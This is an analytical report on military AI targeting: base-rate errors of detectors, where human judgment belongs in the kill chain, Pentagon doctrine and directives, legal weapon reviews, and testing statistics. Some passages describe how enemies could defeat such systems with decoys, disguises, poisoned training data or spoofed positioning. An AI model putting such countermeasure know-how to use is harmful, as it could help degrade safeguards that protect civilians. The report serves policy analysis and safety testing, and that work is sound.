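The guide still appears to be available. An undated page from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), *Responsible AI (RAI) Toolkit*, presents the toolkit that includes the guide as a resource for self-evaluation. Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports that the Pentagon renamed CDAO in November 2026 and said that its mission and existing programmes would continue. The department's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the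 Product Life Cycle* describes a plan to expand the guide into a defence-specific risk management framework in fiscal year 2024, but no such framework appears to be public.

Few people are available to promote or check the use of such tools. The office that oversees responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Officials counted 378 AI use cases across the department that same month, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office. The services and agencies do most of the implementing themselves, so the office's three staff were not assessing all of these uses. But a team that skipped the guide, or scored its own project generously, had little reason to expect headquarters to follow up.

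*The Calculus of Caution* (Swanson, 2024) describes a framework the Army was then building to sort AI into three layers by how much protection it needs. All AI tools get the basic safeguards of Layer 1, which are enough for something like a navigation app that finds a lunch spot. Layer 2 adds protection for software of strategic value to a smaller group of users, and Layer 3 has the strongest defences, for models that "cannot be compromised". Swanson, then the Army's deputy assistant secretary for data, engineering and software, compares the layers to locks. A bank vault needs a better lock than a child's piggy bank, and putting the vault's lock on the piggy bank would waste money.

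Her framework mainly covers protection against an enemy who steals a model or poisons its training data. She defines risk as the possibility of failing to achieve the Army's objectives, and says some potential for harm or injury has to be tolerated. If nobody had tampered with System C but it often mistook schools for command posts, it might therefore look safe until the mistakes began to hinder the campaign. The layers can help a programme decide how much to spend on security, but its engineers would still need the safety standard, or something like it, to deal with harm to civilians.

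### A worked example: when real targets are rare

The share of a detector's proposed targets that are wrong depends on both its error rates and the base rate, which is how common real targets are where the army uses the detector. Testers who know only the error rates therefore cannot calculate that share.

A detector searches drone footage for enemy trucks. It finds 95% of them and wrongly flags 2% of other vehicles. In a city behind the front, it examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are enemy trucks. It flags 95 of the trucks and 198 of the other 9,900 vehicles, so only 32% of its 293 flags are right.

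The army then uses the same detector on a road at the front, where 5,000 of 10,000 vehicles are enemy trucks. It flags 4,750 of these and 100 other vehicles, so 98% of its flags are right. This share is higher only because the road has fewer civilian vehicles to mistake for trucks and far more trucks to find.

Now an officer checks every flag. Careful and hurried reviewers both reject 5% of the true flags, but a careful reviewer rejects 90% of the false ones and a hurried reviewer rejects only half.

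| | Flags that are right | Wrong targets approved by a careful reviewer | Wrong targets approved by a hurried reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| City, 100 enemy trucks | 95 of 293 (32%) | 20 of 110 (18%) | 99 of 189 (52%) |
| Front, 5,000 enemy trucks | 4,750 of 4,850 (98%) | 10 of 4,523 (0.2%) | 50 of 4,563 (1%) |

In the city, nearly one in five approved targets is still wrong after a careful check, and most are wrong after a hurried one. An officer who spent last month at the front, where almost every flag was right, would probably trust the detector far too much in the city.

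The same calculation is quicker with odds. The city has 1 enemy truck for every 99 other vehicles. The detector is 47.5 times as likely to flag an enemy truck as another vehicle (95% divided by 2%), and the careful reviewer is 9.5 times as likely to approve a true flag as a false one (95% divided by 10%). Multiplying 1/99 by 47.5 and by 9.5 gives about 4.6 right targets for each wrong one, so about 18% of approved targets are wrong, as the table shows. For the hurried reviewer, the last factor is 1.9 instead of 9.5.

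To bring the share of wrong targets in the city down to 1%, a reviewer would have to reject all but about one of the 198 false flags while still accepting 95% of the true ones. Few officers could do that from drone footage alone. Changing the detector may be more realistic. Engineers could make it stricter, so that it finds 80% of the enemy trucks but wrongly flags only 0.2% of other vehicles. About 20 of its 100 flags would then be wrong before anyone reviewed them, roughly as many errors as the careful reviewer left. But the detector would miss 20 enemy trucks instead of 5.

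These percentages refer to approved targets, not deaths. Some of the wrongly approved trucks will be empty, and staff still have to estimate the civilian harm from each planned strike. But the estimate may not reveal the error if they count the driver as an enemy soldier.

### What the calculation leaves out

The example assumes a known base rate, but in a war that is often part of what the army is trying to find out. If intelligence staff believe there are 500 enemy trucks in the city when there are 100, they will expect about 71% of the flags to be right rather than 32%. The error rates are uncertain too, especially for rare failures, because ruling out a failure rate of one in a million by testing alone would take millions of trials.

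The enemy also changes these rates, so an estimate based on last year's war does not account for what the enemy has learned since. If it parks 500 convincing dummy trucks around the city and the detector flags 95% of them, the number of flags rises from 293 to 768 and the share that are correct falls to 12%. Striking most of these dummies would waste a munition without killing anyone. Civilians are in more danger if the enemy starts moving troops in ordinary delivery vans, because engineers who adjust the detector to find those vans will also make it flag more civilian delivery vans.

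The example also assumes that the reviewer is equally good at catching every kind of false flag. But the reviewer may make the same mistakes as the detector if both use the same blurred image or outdated register. Suppose 40 of the 198 false flags in the city come from an old list of army vehicles that have since been sold to farmers. The careful reviewer consults that list too and approves all 40, but still rejects 90% of the other false flags. The share of wrong targets then rises from 18% to 38%. A second reviewer who used the same list would also approve the 40, but a phone call to someone who knew about the sale could remove them all.

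Shared errors can also get into the records that staff use for the next estimate. Annett and Giordano warn of a loop in which people infer the results of their decisions from the same data systems that informed those decisions. If nobody inspects the wrecks in the city, the staff may record all 110 approved targets as enemy trucks. The detector's record will then look perfect, and the next officer will have less reason to doubt the detector.

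### The risk of not using the system

Not using a system can also lead to deaths. Suppose soldiers who aim by hand stop 60 of every 100 attacking drones and System A stops 90. Switching System A off would then let 30 more through. A safety assessment that counts only the aircraft System A might hit by mistake leaves out the soldiers those drones would kill. The armed forces should estimate those deaths with the same care and evidence as the gun's failures, because it is easy to claim that any weapon is needed.

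For Systems B and C, the comparison depends on what the army would do without them. Without System B, a commander might wait, or might fire a hundred unguided shells at the field where the tanks were last seen, which could be worse for the farm workers. Without System C, analysts would still pick buildings by hand and make mistakes. System C's errors should therefore be compared with those of tired analysts who have the same deadline and the same satellite images. Showing that it makes errors is not enough to reject it.

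Lower error rates do not guarantee less harm, because software also increases the number of targets. A staff that approves 10 targets a day and gets 20% of them wrong makes two errors a day. If System C halves the error rate but helps the staff approve 100 targets a day, they make ten. More strikes might shorten the war and save lives overall, but an army that wants to count this in the system's favour needs evidence, which would be hard to get in advance.

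In a January 2026 strategy, the Department of War (2026) gave its staff a general instruction to treat moving too slowly as a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". The strategy listed policies on testing, evaluation and certification among the possible "blockers", and created a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. The safety standard is the department's own document, not a statute, so the board could presumably waive parts of it. The strategy also ordered the AI office to align all existing AI policy guidance with it, which could affect the risk guide.

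There is a serious argument for speed. An opponent who fields working AI first could kill many soldiers while the other side is still assessing risks, and Swanson also argues that the pace of change on the battlefield rules out abstaining. But the strength of the argument depends on the use, which a general rule that delay is worse than error doesn't take into account. The argument is strongest for System A, where the attack has already begun and the targets are mostly machines. It is much weaker for System C in a city, where an extra day of checking may do little harm because buildings don't move.

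Delay mostly endangers the army's own soldiers, while a mistaken ranking mostly endangers people who live near the target and have no part in the decision. Adding the two risks into a single total can hide this difference, so an assessment should list the risk to each group separately before anyone weighs one against the other.

Commanders could also allow partial use. They could let System A fire automatically only during mass attacks, when aiming by hand won't work, and require a soldier to approve each shot the rest of the time. The gun would then have fewer chances to hit a light aircraft by mistake, but it would respond more slowly to a single drone.

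## Deciding where human judgment sits in the chain of decisions

When a soldier approves System A's shots one at a time, each decision concerns a drone the soldier can see on the console. A commander who sets the gun to automatic fire decides in advance about every drone that arrives over the next twelve hours. Both exercise judgment over the use of force, and neither the US standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" nor the British standard of "appropriate human oversight" settles which of them should decide. The Cove cites the British standard from a Ministry of Defence publication of November 2024. Designers and commanders have to work out where the human decision belongs for each use.

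### The targeting cycle

Armed forces commonly divide an attack into six steps, which officers call the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) traces the sequence to an October 1996 speech in which General Ronald Fogleman, the head of the US Air Force, predicted that it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target" anything that moves on the Earth's surface. The US doctrine manual *JP 3-60* (2018) uses the steps for dynamic targeting, meaning attacks on targets that staff discover too late for the ordinary planning process. *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, from the military reference publisher The Lightning Press, applies the same steps to defence against drones.

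Suppose that a reconnaissance drone films a truck near a village, and that the truck may be carrying rockets.

In the find step, staff search for anything that might be a target. Software can go through far more video and intercepted signals than people can. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led US forces in the Middle East from 2016 to 2019, recalls in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* that his command often left a lot of information "on the floor" because it lacked analysts. According to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), more than 179 data feeds now flow into the Maven Smart System, and large language models raised the number of targets it could process in a day from about 1,000 to 5,000. People still decide what to search for and where. If they then take no part until the next step, they will see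 only what the software flagged and won't know if it missed, for example, a rocket launcher under a net.

To fix the target, staff establish exactly where the truck is and what it is. Software can compare the image with a library of vehicles and calculate coordinates. An officer then decides whether the evidence is good enough to treat this truck as military, which soldiers call positive identification. Italy's reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (2016), places this decision at the fix step in dynamic targeting. If the officer decides before the search begins, they can only judge a type of truck, and nobody will notice that this one is carrying irrigation pipes. After the fix step, a pilot may already be on the way, and it takes more courage to say that the plan rests on a mistake.

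The truck then drives off, and staff have to track it. Software can follow it from one camera to the next without getting tired. But if the truck goes under a bridge and two similar trucks come out, someone has to decide whether the earlier identification still holds. If human review ended after the fix step, the software may keep following the wrong truck under the old label.

In the target step, a commander decides whether to attack, when, and with which weapon. Software can match weapons to targets, estimate blast damage, and suggest alternatives increasingly quickly. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes a tool built from software agents, which are programs that carry out several steps by themselves. The commander still has to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage. In Modern War Institute's *Targeting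 at Machine Speed*, Jesse Crifasi, a retired army targeting officer, argues that AI should assist this judgment without replacing it, and that doctrine must specify the points where humans are required to intervene. He gives the word "destroy" as an example of what a general-purpose language model can get wrong. To targeting staff, it means that the target can't perform its main function for the rest of the mission, which is more than physical damage.

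A commander who approves a strike on a truck an hour in advance doesn't know who will be near the truck when the weapon arrives. A pilot who makes the decision instead has more recent images but little time to question the intelligence.

Once someone releases the weapon in the engage step, software can steer it to the truck. A person still watching may be able to turn it away if a bus stops alongside. Pictures from a missile's camera are good for noticing that sort of change but poor for discovering that the truck never carried rockets, so a late decision can't replace careful identification earlier.

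Finally, staff assess the result. Software can compare images from before and after the strike, while people decide whether the weapon hit the intended target and whether to attack again. They may need to wait for smoke to clear, but if they wait until the end of the week, another crew may make the same mistake and attack a second truck.

### Deciding in advance

A commander can make several of these decisions before a weapon starts searching, by limiting the types of target, the area and the duration. The commander limits System B to two models of tank, in a 5 km by 5 km area of farmland, for 30 minutes. Limits on area and time protect civilians mainly by keeping the munition away from them.

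Suppose the box contains four tractors at launch and another civilian vehicle drives in every ten minutes. In a half-hour flight, the munition would examine seven civilian vehicles. If it mistakes one in 14,000 such vehicles for a tank, the chance that it attacks one during that flight is about 1 in 2,000. In a two-hour flight it would examine 16, and the chance would rise to about 1 in 875. With the same software, the chance would be about 1 in 20 over a main road with 700 civilian vehicles.

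An early decision with no time limit can stay in force long after the reasons for it have gone. Dean Korsak, a retired US Air Force lieutenant colonel, told Task & Purpose that a landmine illustrates lasting problems with autonomous weapons because it cannot distinguish friend from foe and is difficult to recall. A farmer may drive over a mine ten years after an officer chose the field where it was laid.

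The information behind an early decision also goes out of date, quickly if the targets can move. In Just Security's scenario of the scattered tank formation, the brigade launches its drones 20 minutes after the sighting. By then, tanks driving at 20 km/h could be anywhere in a circle of about 140 square kilometres, more than five times the area of System B's box. If the drones need another 20 minutes to get there, the circle grows to about 560 square kilometres. The commander can enlarge the box, which brings in more tractors, or keep it small and accept that most of the tanks may have left.

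A decision made early also depends on the weapon behaving as expected. An adjunct law professor quoted by ABC17 News says that users of an autonomous system need confidence that it will stay within what the law of targeting allows. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), warns that a targeting algorithm trained in one environment will give confident but wrong answers in another. A commander who cannot intervene later therefore needs better test results than one who can still stop the attack, and those results must come from terrain and weather like those where the attack will take place.

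### What decides the placement

The time a person has to decide is the total time available, minus the time the machine needs to detect the target and the time an order needs to take effect. System A has 40 seconds after a drone appears on radar. If the gun needs 10 seconds to identify and follow the drone, and must open fire 5 seconds before it arrives, the soldier has 25 seconds to decide. If thirty drones arrive together, the soldier has less than one second for each. Even a longer deadline can rule out most checking. In the case on The Cove's site, the officer has 90 seconds to authorise a strike and 30 seconds for legal advice, which is enough for a prepared question but not for a search for new evidence.

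Human judgment matters most just before a step that nobody can undo. If System C ranks a warehouse too high, an officer can move it down the list, but a strike on the warehouse is irreversible. Wondrasek (2026), in *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, describes Eli Talbert's proposal to separate finding targets from engaging them, so that the analyst who suggests a target is not the commander who authorises the attack. Talbert would also keep the irreversible parts of the process slow, which would let the armed forces speed up their searches without shortening the last check. But a step can become hard to undo before anyone fires. Once a staff has assigned aircraft, tankers and rescue crews to a list of targets, removing one building may disrupt ten other attacks.

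The more civilians there are, the stronger the case for having someone look at the particular target shortly before the attack. If a gun fires at a decoy balloon in an empty sky, the army mostly loses ammunition, and limits set in advance may be enough. In a city, people move in and out of an area every hour, so limiting where the weapon can fire can't keep it away from them. ARI describes autonomy spreading from constrained air defence to ground and urban operations. It also expects "on the loop" supervision to collapse under realistic conditions, partly because decision times are short and people tend to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, which is known as automation bias.

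A late decision usually also needs a working radio link. According to CSIS, most uncrewed systems depend on a continuous connection to an operator, and drones without one fall out of the sky or drift off course. Designers therefore have to choose what a weapon does if it requests approval and receives no reply. An enemy with a jammer can stop the attack if the weapon is designed to give up, or remove the human decision if it is designed to attack anyway.

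Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, the June 2025 drone attack on Russian airfields, suggests a partial solution. Just Security reports that operators selected the final target groups on their screens, while onboard software could correct a drone's path after it lost the signal. Because the human decision came before the final approach, a drone that lost its signal during the approach was not necessarily wasted.

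The value of human review also depends on what information the person has that the machine lacks. If System A's console shows only the radar track that the gun's software has already used, the soldier's approval adds little. A separate camera or a phone line to the nearest control tower would let the soldier check that track against other information.

These considerations can conflict. Beside a civilian airport, the soldier would need to decide late and carefully because of the number of passengers, but an approaching drone would leave hardly any time to do so. Moving the soldier to a different step doesn't solve that, so the army would need another safeguard, such as a mechanical stop that keeps the gun from pointing at the flight path, or a different weapon.

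For the uses described earlier, a reasonable division of work might look like this:

| Step | System A: base-defence gun | System B: searching munition | System C: building-ranking software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Radar and cameras detect the drone | Scouts report the brigade; the munition searches for single vehicles | Software ranks buildings; officers also sample low-ranked ones |
| Fix | Software identifies the drone; the soldier checks a camera if there is time | Software matches the vehicle to two tank models | An officer confirms the building's use from another source |
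| Track | Software | Software | Analysts watch for civilians moving in |
| Target | The commander sets the rules at activation | The commander sets the target types, box and time limit at launch | A commander approves each building |
| Engage | The soldier approves shots at a lone drone, but can only stop the gun in a mass attack | The munition attacks without further approval | A crew attacks; the commander can call it off until release |
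| Assess | The soldier reports what the gun hit | A reconnaissance drone films the wrecks | Analysts who did not nominate the building check the result |

System A can switch between arrangements because its commander can tell a lone drone from a mass attack. With System B, people exercise nearly all their judgment when deciding whether to launch. A video link and an abort button would add a later decision, but if the commander launches forty munitions at once, someone has to watch forty screens. System C leaves the most room for human judgment because buildings don't move and officers can consult people who know the area. Time pressure for System C comes mostly from the length of the list, which the army controls.

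### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

On 25 June 2026, Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg that the Pentagon had approved a new version of its 2018 joint targeting doctrine in April. The new version is not public. Wondrasek quotes a passage that describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and presents them as a step beyond current systems, which keep a person in the loop. In Amoussou's narrower summary, a human operator initiates each action under the current rules, while the new text describes future systems in which AI could start certain steps under human supervision.

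The Pentagon has not released the document, so the public knows it only through Bloomberg's report, other outlets' accounts of that report and officials' comments. A representative of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Bloomberg that the revision followed several years of work and included lessons from recent operations. A defence official said that the AI tools the Pentagon uses do not select and strike targets autonomously. The quoted fragments include a goal to "increase the tempo of operations", a warning that AI "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and advice that staffs avoid "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". Wondrasek says the document offers no ethical guidelines for those dilemmas.

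The "actions" that software initiates could include sending a reconnaissance drone back for another picture or firing a missile. If software may start only the find, fix and track steps, the same people still decide whether to attack. Wondrasek, writing on a software company's blog, reads the passage as ending the assumption that a human always pulls the trigger. The quoted words don't establish that, but the defence official's statement doesn't rule it out, because the official was describing present tools and the doctrine is about the future.

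If monitoring did extend to attacks, the main change would be what happens when a person does nothing. Suppose software recommends 100 strikes in an afternoon and the officer on duty has time to review only 80. The other 20 don't happen if each strike needs approval, but they go ahead unchecked if the officer only monitors. The public fragments don't show which rule applies, or how long the software must wait for an objection.

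Doctrine guides how commanders and staffs run operations, but it does not by itself approve a weapon. An autonomous weapon would still have to meet Directive 3000.09. Software that only initiates the earlier steps might not have to, because of a gap in the directive that has caused a separate debate.

### Whether the directive should cover decision-support software

Decision-support software isn't itself a weapon, so Directive 3000.09 doesn't clearly cover it. In June 2026, NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, CSIS notes. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new text appears to be public. Congress has been considering a defence bill that would require human judgment in planning attacks, but NOTUS finds that the bill doesn't specify what that judgment would involve.

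In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the update to include software that only recommends. Officials usually answer such proposals by pointing to the last step in the process. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, has said that humans always make the final decisions. Rosen and Anderson-Samways accept that a person formally authorises the attack, but they object that the software has already structured the decision before that person enters it.

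System C's list, for example, steers officers towards the buildings at the top. It also leaves out alternatives to an attack, such as watching a building for another day.

In an example from the memo, an analyst learns that a target is preparing to move and asks the software for ways to strike it with forces already in place. The software proposes a munition with a larger blast radius and updates its estimate of civilian harm. The commander and a military lawyer can then weigh that harm against the risk that the target escapes. But if they see only this proposal, they can't compare it with a smaller bomb that could arrive twenty minutes later. The analyst's request narrowed the options along with the software, so a line on the screen stating what the request excluded would help.

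Commanders have long worked from shortlists prepared by their staff. But a commander can ask an analyst what she left out, and another analyst might have left out something else. When many headquarters share the same software, it can repeat one omission in all of them faster than anyone can investigate. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, warns that when people and machines work at different paces, the technology may end up driving human decisions.

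Bondar and Mande at CSIS also want a wider directive, although they would like the United States to field autonomy faster. They conclude that only software can coordinate the hundreds of thousands of drones Ukraine uses each month, because a Ukrainian or Russian strike with a single small drone typically takes three to six people. They expect software eventually to make decisions across the whole kill chain. An official who reviews each drone separately would then miss the program that assigns all their targets. Bondar and Mande add that the June memorandum already treats AI as a stack of layers and requires controllability, the ability to monitor and correct a system's outcomes, for both the AI and the munitions it directs.

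Noah Tan, in Just Security, thinks the definitions need an update rather than an overhaul. He wants the Pentagon to specify how narrowly an operator must define a "specific target group" and how the existing categories apply to AI agents that plan and carry out several steps. He also grants that autonomy may come to lie mainly in a network of connected platforms, which would make rules written for single weapons harder to apply. He and CSIS disagree more about how much of the text has to change than about the problem itself.

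CSIS's definition, which covers any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, is very wide and might include a program that schedules fuel deliveries for bombers. If every such program had to go through the directive's flow chart for senior approval, top officials would have less time to review System B.

The disagreement over System C is about whether officers catch the software's errors before they approve a target. If officers who examine a building catch most of them, it makes sense to treat software that recommends targets differently from weapons that select them. But if officers mostly follow the list, the software is in effect selecting the targets, and there is little reason to examine it less thoroughly than System B.

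The Pentagon could also cover System C without sending it to top officials. Rosen and Anderson-Samways ask for a named person accountable for each engagement, readable records of the software's reasoning, a legal review, and careful human review of each AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle.

That last demand takes the most work. If a check takes ten minutes and each target needs four checks before a strike, checking the 5,000 targets that Maven can reportedly process in a day would take about 3,300 hours, the work of more than 400 officers on eight-hour shifts. But US forces don't attack everything they process. In a sworn declaration that Task & Purpose confirmed as authentic, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that the military had used AI to strike 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours, or about 500 a day. Four checks on each of those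 would take some 330 hours a day, the work of 42 officers. They would need the right training and access to independent sources, but a force that can deliver 2,000 munitions in four days can probably find 42 such officers.

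## Legal review and testing

Before a commander can launch System B, a lawyer must decide whether the army may lawfully use the munition, and testers must find out what it does in flight. The lawyer and the testers need each other's work. The lawyer wants to know how often the munition mistakes a tractor for a tank, and the testers can't measure that usefully until someone tells them where the army plans to use it.

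### Where the duty to review weapons comes from

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined the protocol to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. This duty applies when a state studies, develops, buys or adopts one. The article leaves the procedure to each state and doesn't require it to publish the result.

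The United States has not joined Additional Protocol I, whose Article 36 requires states to review new weapons, but it has reviewed its own as a matter of policy since 1974, three years before the protocol existed. Lawyers disagree about whether international law requires it to, and Michael Meier sets out both positions in *Unleashing Drone Dominance* (2025), a post for the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy. The International Committee of the Red Cross considers the duty arguably binding on all states, while the Department of Defense finds too little state practice to support that view. The disagreement matters little while the department's own rules require a review. If a defence secretary dropped those rules, no treaty would oblige the United States to keep reviewing its weapons, but Article 36 would still bind allies such as Britain.

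Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, two US Army officers, describe those rules in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. One directive requires a legal review of every new or modified weapon, and another requires an authorised attorney to carry it out. In the Army, the National Security Law Division usually does this on behalf of the service's most senior uniformed lawyer. As Meier notes, Army regulations call for a review early in a weapon's acquisition and a final one before fielding. Engineers can still change the design cheaply after the early review, but only the final one can draw on full test results.

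### What the lawyers ask

The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* gives reviewers three questions about the weapon itself.

Reviewers check whether the weapon belongs to a prohibited category. Treaties ban biological weapons and lasers designed to blind, for example. The answer can differ between allies, because most NATO members, but not the United States, have banned anti-personnel mines by treaty. No treaty in force bans autonomous weapons as a category, so System B passes this check.

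A legal review checks whether a weapon's design causes unnecessary suffering, meaning injury to enemy soldiers that serves no military purpose. Weapons that injure with fragments X-rays can't detect fail this test because the fragments make wounds harder to treat without making the weapon more effective. Software hardly affects the result, since System B's warhead does the same damage whether a person or a program chose the tank.

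A weapon fails legal review if it is inherently indiscriminate, meaning that nobody can direct it at a particular military target. The usual example is the bomb-carrying balloons that Japan released in the Second World War to drift across the Pacific. System B would also fail if its detector could not tell tanks from tractors in any setting. But if the detector works well in open farmland and badly in suburbs, the system isn't inherently indiscriminate, because the army can use it lawfully in at least one kind of place.

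Lawyers must therefore also ask whether forces can use the weapon lawfully in the intended circumstances. McKee and Colclough write that lawyers assess restrictions on a weapon's use, evaluate the plan for using it, and may recommend training, doctrine or rules of engagement.

This last question is fairly easy for a rifle, because the lawyer can rely on the person aiming it to tell a soldier from a farmer. System B's software helps make that distinction after launch, so the lawyer has to judge in advance whether it will do so well enough in the places where commanders will send it. In the earlier example, the munition was about a hundred times as likely to attack a civilian vehicle when flying over a main road as when flying over quiet farmland. A one-word opinion of "lawful" would cover both flights. A more useful opinion would approve the munition only for use against two named tank models,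 in rural areas, for at most 30 minutes, and cite the tests that support each limit.

The law sets no maximum error rate for the lawyer to compare with the test results. The commander must still judge proportionality at launch, because the lawyer could not know a year earlier that refugees would be camping in the field.

The three questions from the manual would reveal very little about System C, because a ranked list of buildings can't itself injure anyone or be aimed. A lawyer still has grounds to examine the system, since the Pentagon's acquisition directive requires information systems as well as weapons to comply with the law of armed conflict. The lawyer would learn more by asking whether officers who use the list still have the time and the independent sources to verify each target, as the law requires.

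### What testing has to show

Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still designing a system and can fix the problems they find. In operational testing, ordinary troops use the system under conditions close to combat. In Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense requires both for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whichever acquisition route a programme takes.

The weapon has to work against an adaptive enemy who takes realistic countermeasures. For System B, one team of testers could play the enemy, with a budget for netting, dummy tanks and jammers. They should see the results of each flight before preparing the next, because a real enemy would also learn from the wreckage from earlier flights. If the developer chooses the decoys, the tests will mostly include ones it has already thought of.

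The weapon must also keep to its commander's limits of time and area. An enemy who sends false satellite signals could make System B misjudge its position by 800 metres. It might then search a village outside its permitted area while its log recorded positions inside it. Testers therefore need to track the munition independently, for example with a ground radar. One method in a Department of Defense guidebook (2025) is runtime assurance, in which a simple program monitors a complicated one and takes over when the complicated one breaks a limit. On System B, this could be a few lines of code that disarm the munition after 30 minutes or when its two ways of measuring position disagree. Engineers can check those lines completely, which they can't do with the neural network that recognises tanks.

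Trained operators have to understand the interface. The directive requires it to show clearly which actions are the operator's and which are the system's, give feedback on the system's status, and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A soldier who believes that System A is waiting for approval, when it is set to automatic fire, will not press the stop button. Testers can freeze the screen during a simulated attack, ask soldiers which mode the gun is in, and count the wrong answers. They should use soldiers with normal training rather than the engineers who designed the screen. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) also lists "calibrated trust" among the things to test, which means that operators rely on the system about as much as its performance deserves.

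Testers must also confirm that programmers can quickly adapt the weapon's algorithms to new data, so that the army can correct a fault found in combat. The directive sets no time limit. A fair measurement would start when someone reports the fault and end when the corrected software is in the munitions. Retraining might take a day, but technicians might then need two months to update 10,000 stored munitions.

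Finally, the directive calls for analysis of unanticipated behaviour. Suppose System B's developer programs each munition to skip any vehicle another munition has already chosen. This works in a test with two munitions and four tanks. With forty munitions and four tanks, the last munitions might select vehicles that look less and less like tanks, and testing munitions one at a time would not reveal the problem.

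### How many trials are enough

Suppose a weapon fails in a fraction *p* of trials, and the trials are independent, so that one result doesn't affect the next. The chance that *n* trials in a row all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers can then ask which failure rate would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure.

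| Trials without a failure | Failure rate that the trials support |
|---|---|
| 30 | Below about 10% |
| 300 | Below 1% |
| 3,000 | Below 0.1% |
| 42,000 | Below 1 in 14,000 |

A weapon that fails 1% of the time has about a 1 in 20 chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. A weapon that passes all 300 may have a true failure rate far below 1%, but 300 trials are too few to show that. To support a rate below 1% with 95% confidence, testers need about 475 trials if one fails and about 630 if two do.

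To rely on the assumed error rate of one civilian vehicle in 14,000, the army would need to test System B on 42,000 civilian vehicles (the last row of the table). Over the farmland in the earlier example, the munition examines seven civilian vehicles per flight, so the tests would take 6,000 flights, or 300 days at 20 flights a day. Over the main road, where it examines 700 per flight, 60 flights would produce the same number. But those vehicles would share one road, and perhaps the same weather and afternoon light, so they would be much weaker evidence than 42,000 vehicles filmed across a whole region and over a year.

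The assumption that testers break most easily is that their trials are independent. If they fly over the same tractor 300 times, the results apply only to that tractor. Testers can also get a misleading result by spreading their trials thinly. Suppose they run 300 trials without a failure, 30 in each of ten conditions such as fog, dusk and snow. The failure rate for that mix is probably below 1%. For snow alone, the 30 trials show only that the rate is probably below about 10%, and an army fighting a winter campaign will meet snow nearly every day.

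The enemy can cause a bigger problem, because it doesn't choose conditions at random. Once it finds a disguise that defeats the detector, it will use that disguise on every tank it can. Testers can't determine the most often the weapon will then fail from trials without the disguise, however many they run.

Simulation and recorded film make it practical to run large numbers of tests. A computer can show a detector 42,000 filmed vehicles overnight, but the result applies only to the army's own film, and a simulated tractor may lack the mud and odd reflections that confuse a real camera. A sensible programme would run a few hundred scenarios both in the air and in the simulator and check whether the same ones go wrong. If the simulator misses half of the faults that appear in flight, its millions of clean trials are weak evidence that the detector is reliable.

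### When retraining calls for a new review

At a symposium in May 2025, lawyers and engineers discussed a scenario in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks so that targeting software no longer recognises them. The obvious response is to retrain the software on pictures of tanks with tyres. McKee and Colclough, who describe the scenario, note that such updates may be needed within hours, and ask at what point they require a new legal review.

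Existing rules only roughly define when a change to a weapon requires a new legal review. Under Army policy, if soldiers modify a weapon in a way that substantially changes its intended use or anticipated effects, the original legal opinion is no longer valid. Meier also thinks that a significant change may require a new review, but that not every change does. Adding delivery vans to System B's target set would clearly be a significant change. Retraining it on tanks with tyres seems not to be, since the targets are still the same two models of tank.

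Retraining a munition's detector can change what the munition does to vehicles that aren't targets, even when the target set stays the same. Suppose the old detector made no errors on recordings of 42,000 civilian vehicles, but the retrained one mistakes six of them for tanks. The average error rate is about 1 in 7,000. But all six are trailers loaded with old tyres, which farmers in many countries use to weigh down the plastic sheets over cattle feed. The recordings contain only 60 such trailers, so the detector gets one in ten of them wrong. A lawyer told only that "the target set is unchanged" would miss the danger, and one who saw only the average might miss it too.

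A reasonable rule for reviewing retrained software would depend on test results as well as the intended use. The original legal opinion could state the error rates and conditions it relies on. If a retrained version stays within them on the full set of tests, including new ones for the vehicles most likely to cause confusion, a lawyer could confirm the opinion within hours. If it doesn't, or if the army wants to use it somewhere new, the lawyer would start a new review. The testers should also keep some recordings secret from the developer, because software retrained every week against the same recordings will eventually do well on them without necessarily doing well on others.

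The Department of Defense directive already has a version of this rule for testing. After a weapon's initial operational tests, any further change must undergo appropriate testing to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded. Testers also look for new "operating states". System A might have four: off, tracking, waiting for approval, and firing automatically. If an update let the gun go from tracking to automatic fire without a command from the soldier, the Pentagon's operational test office could require new operational tests of the whole system, even if the aiming software had not changed.

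The main objection to legal review and testing is the time they take. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) points out that testing can take longer than a developer needs to produce the next version, so reviewers may approve software that is already out of date. Small changes to the training data can also shift a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to interpret, so testers can't check only the part that changed.

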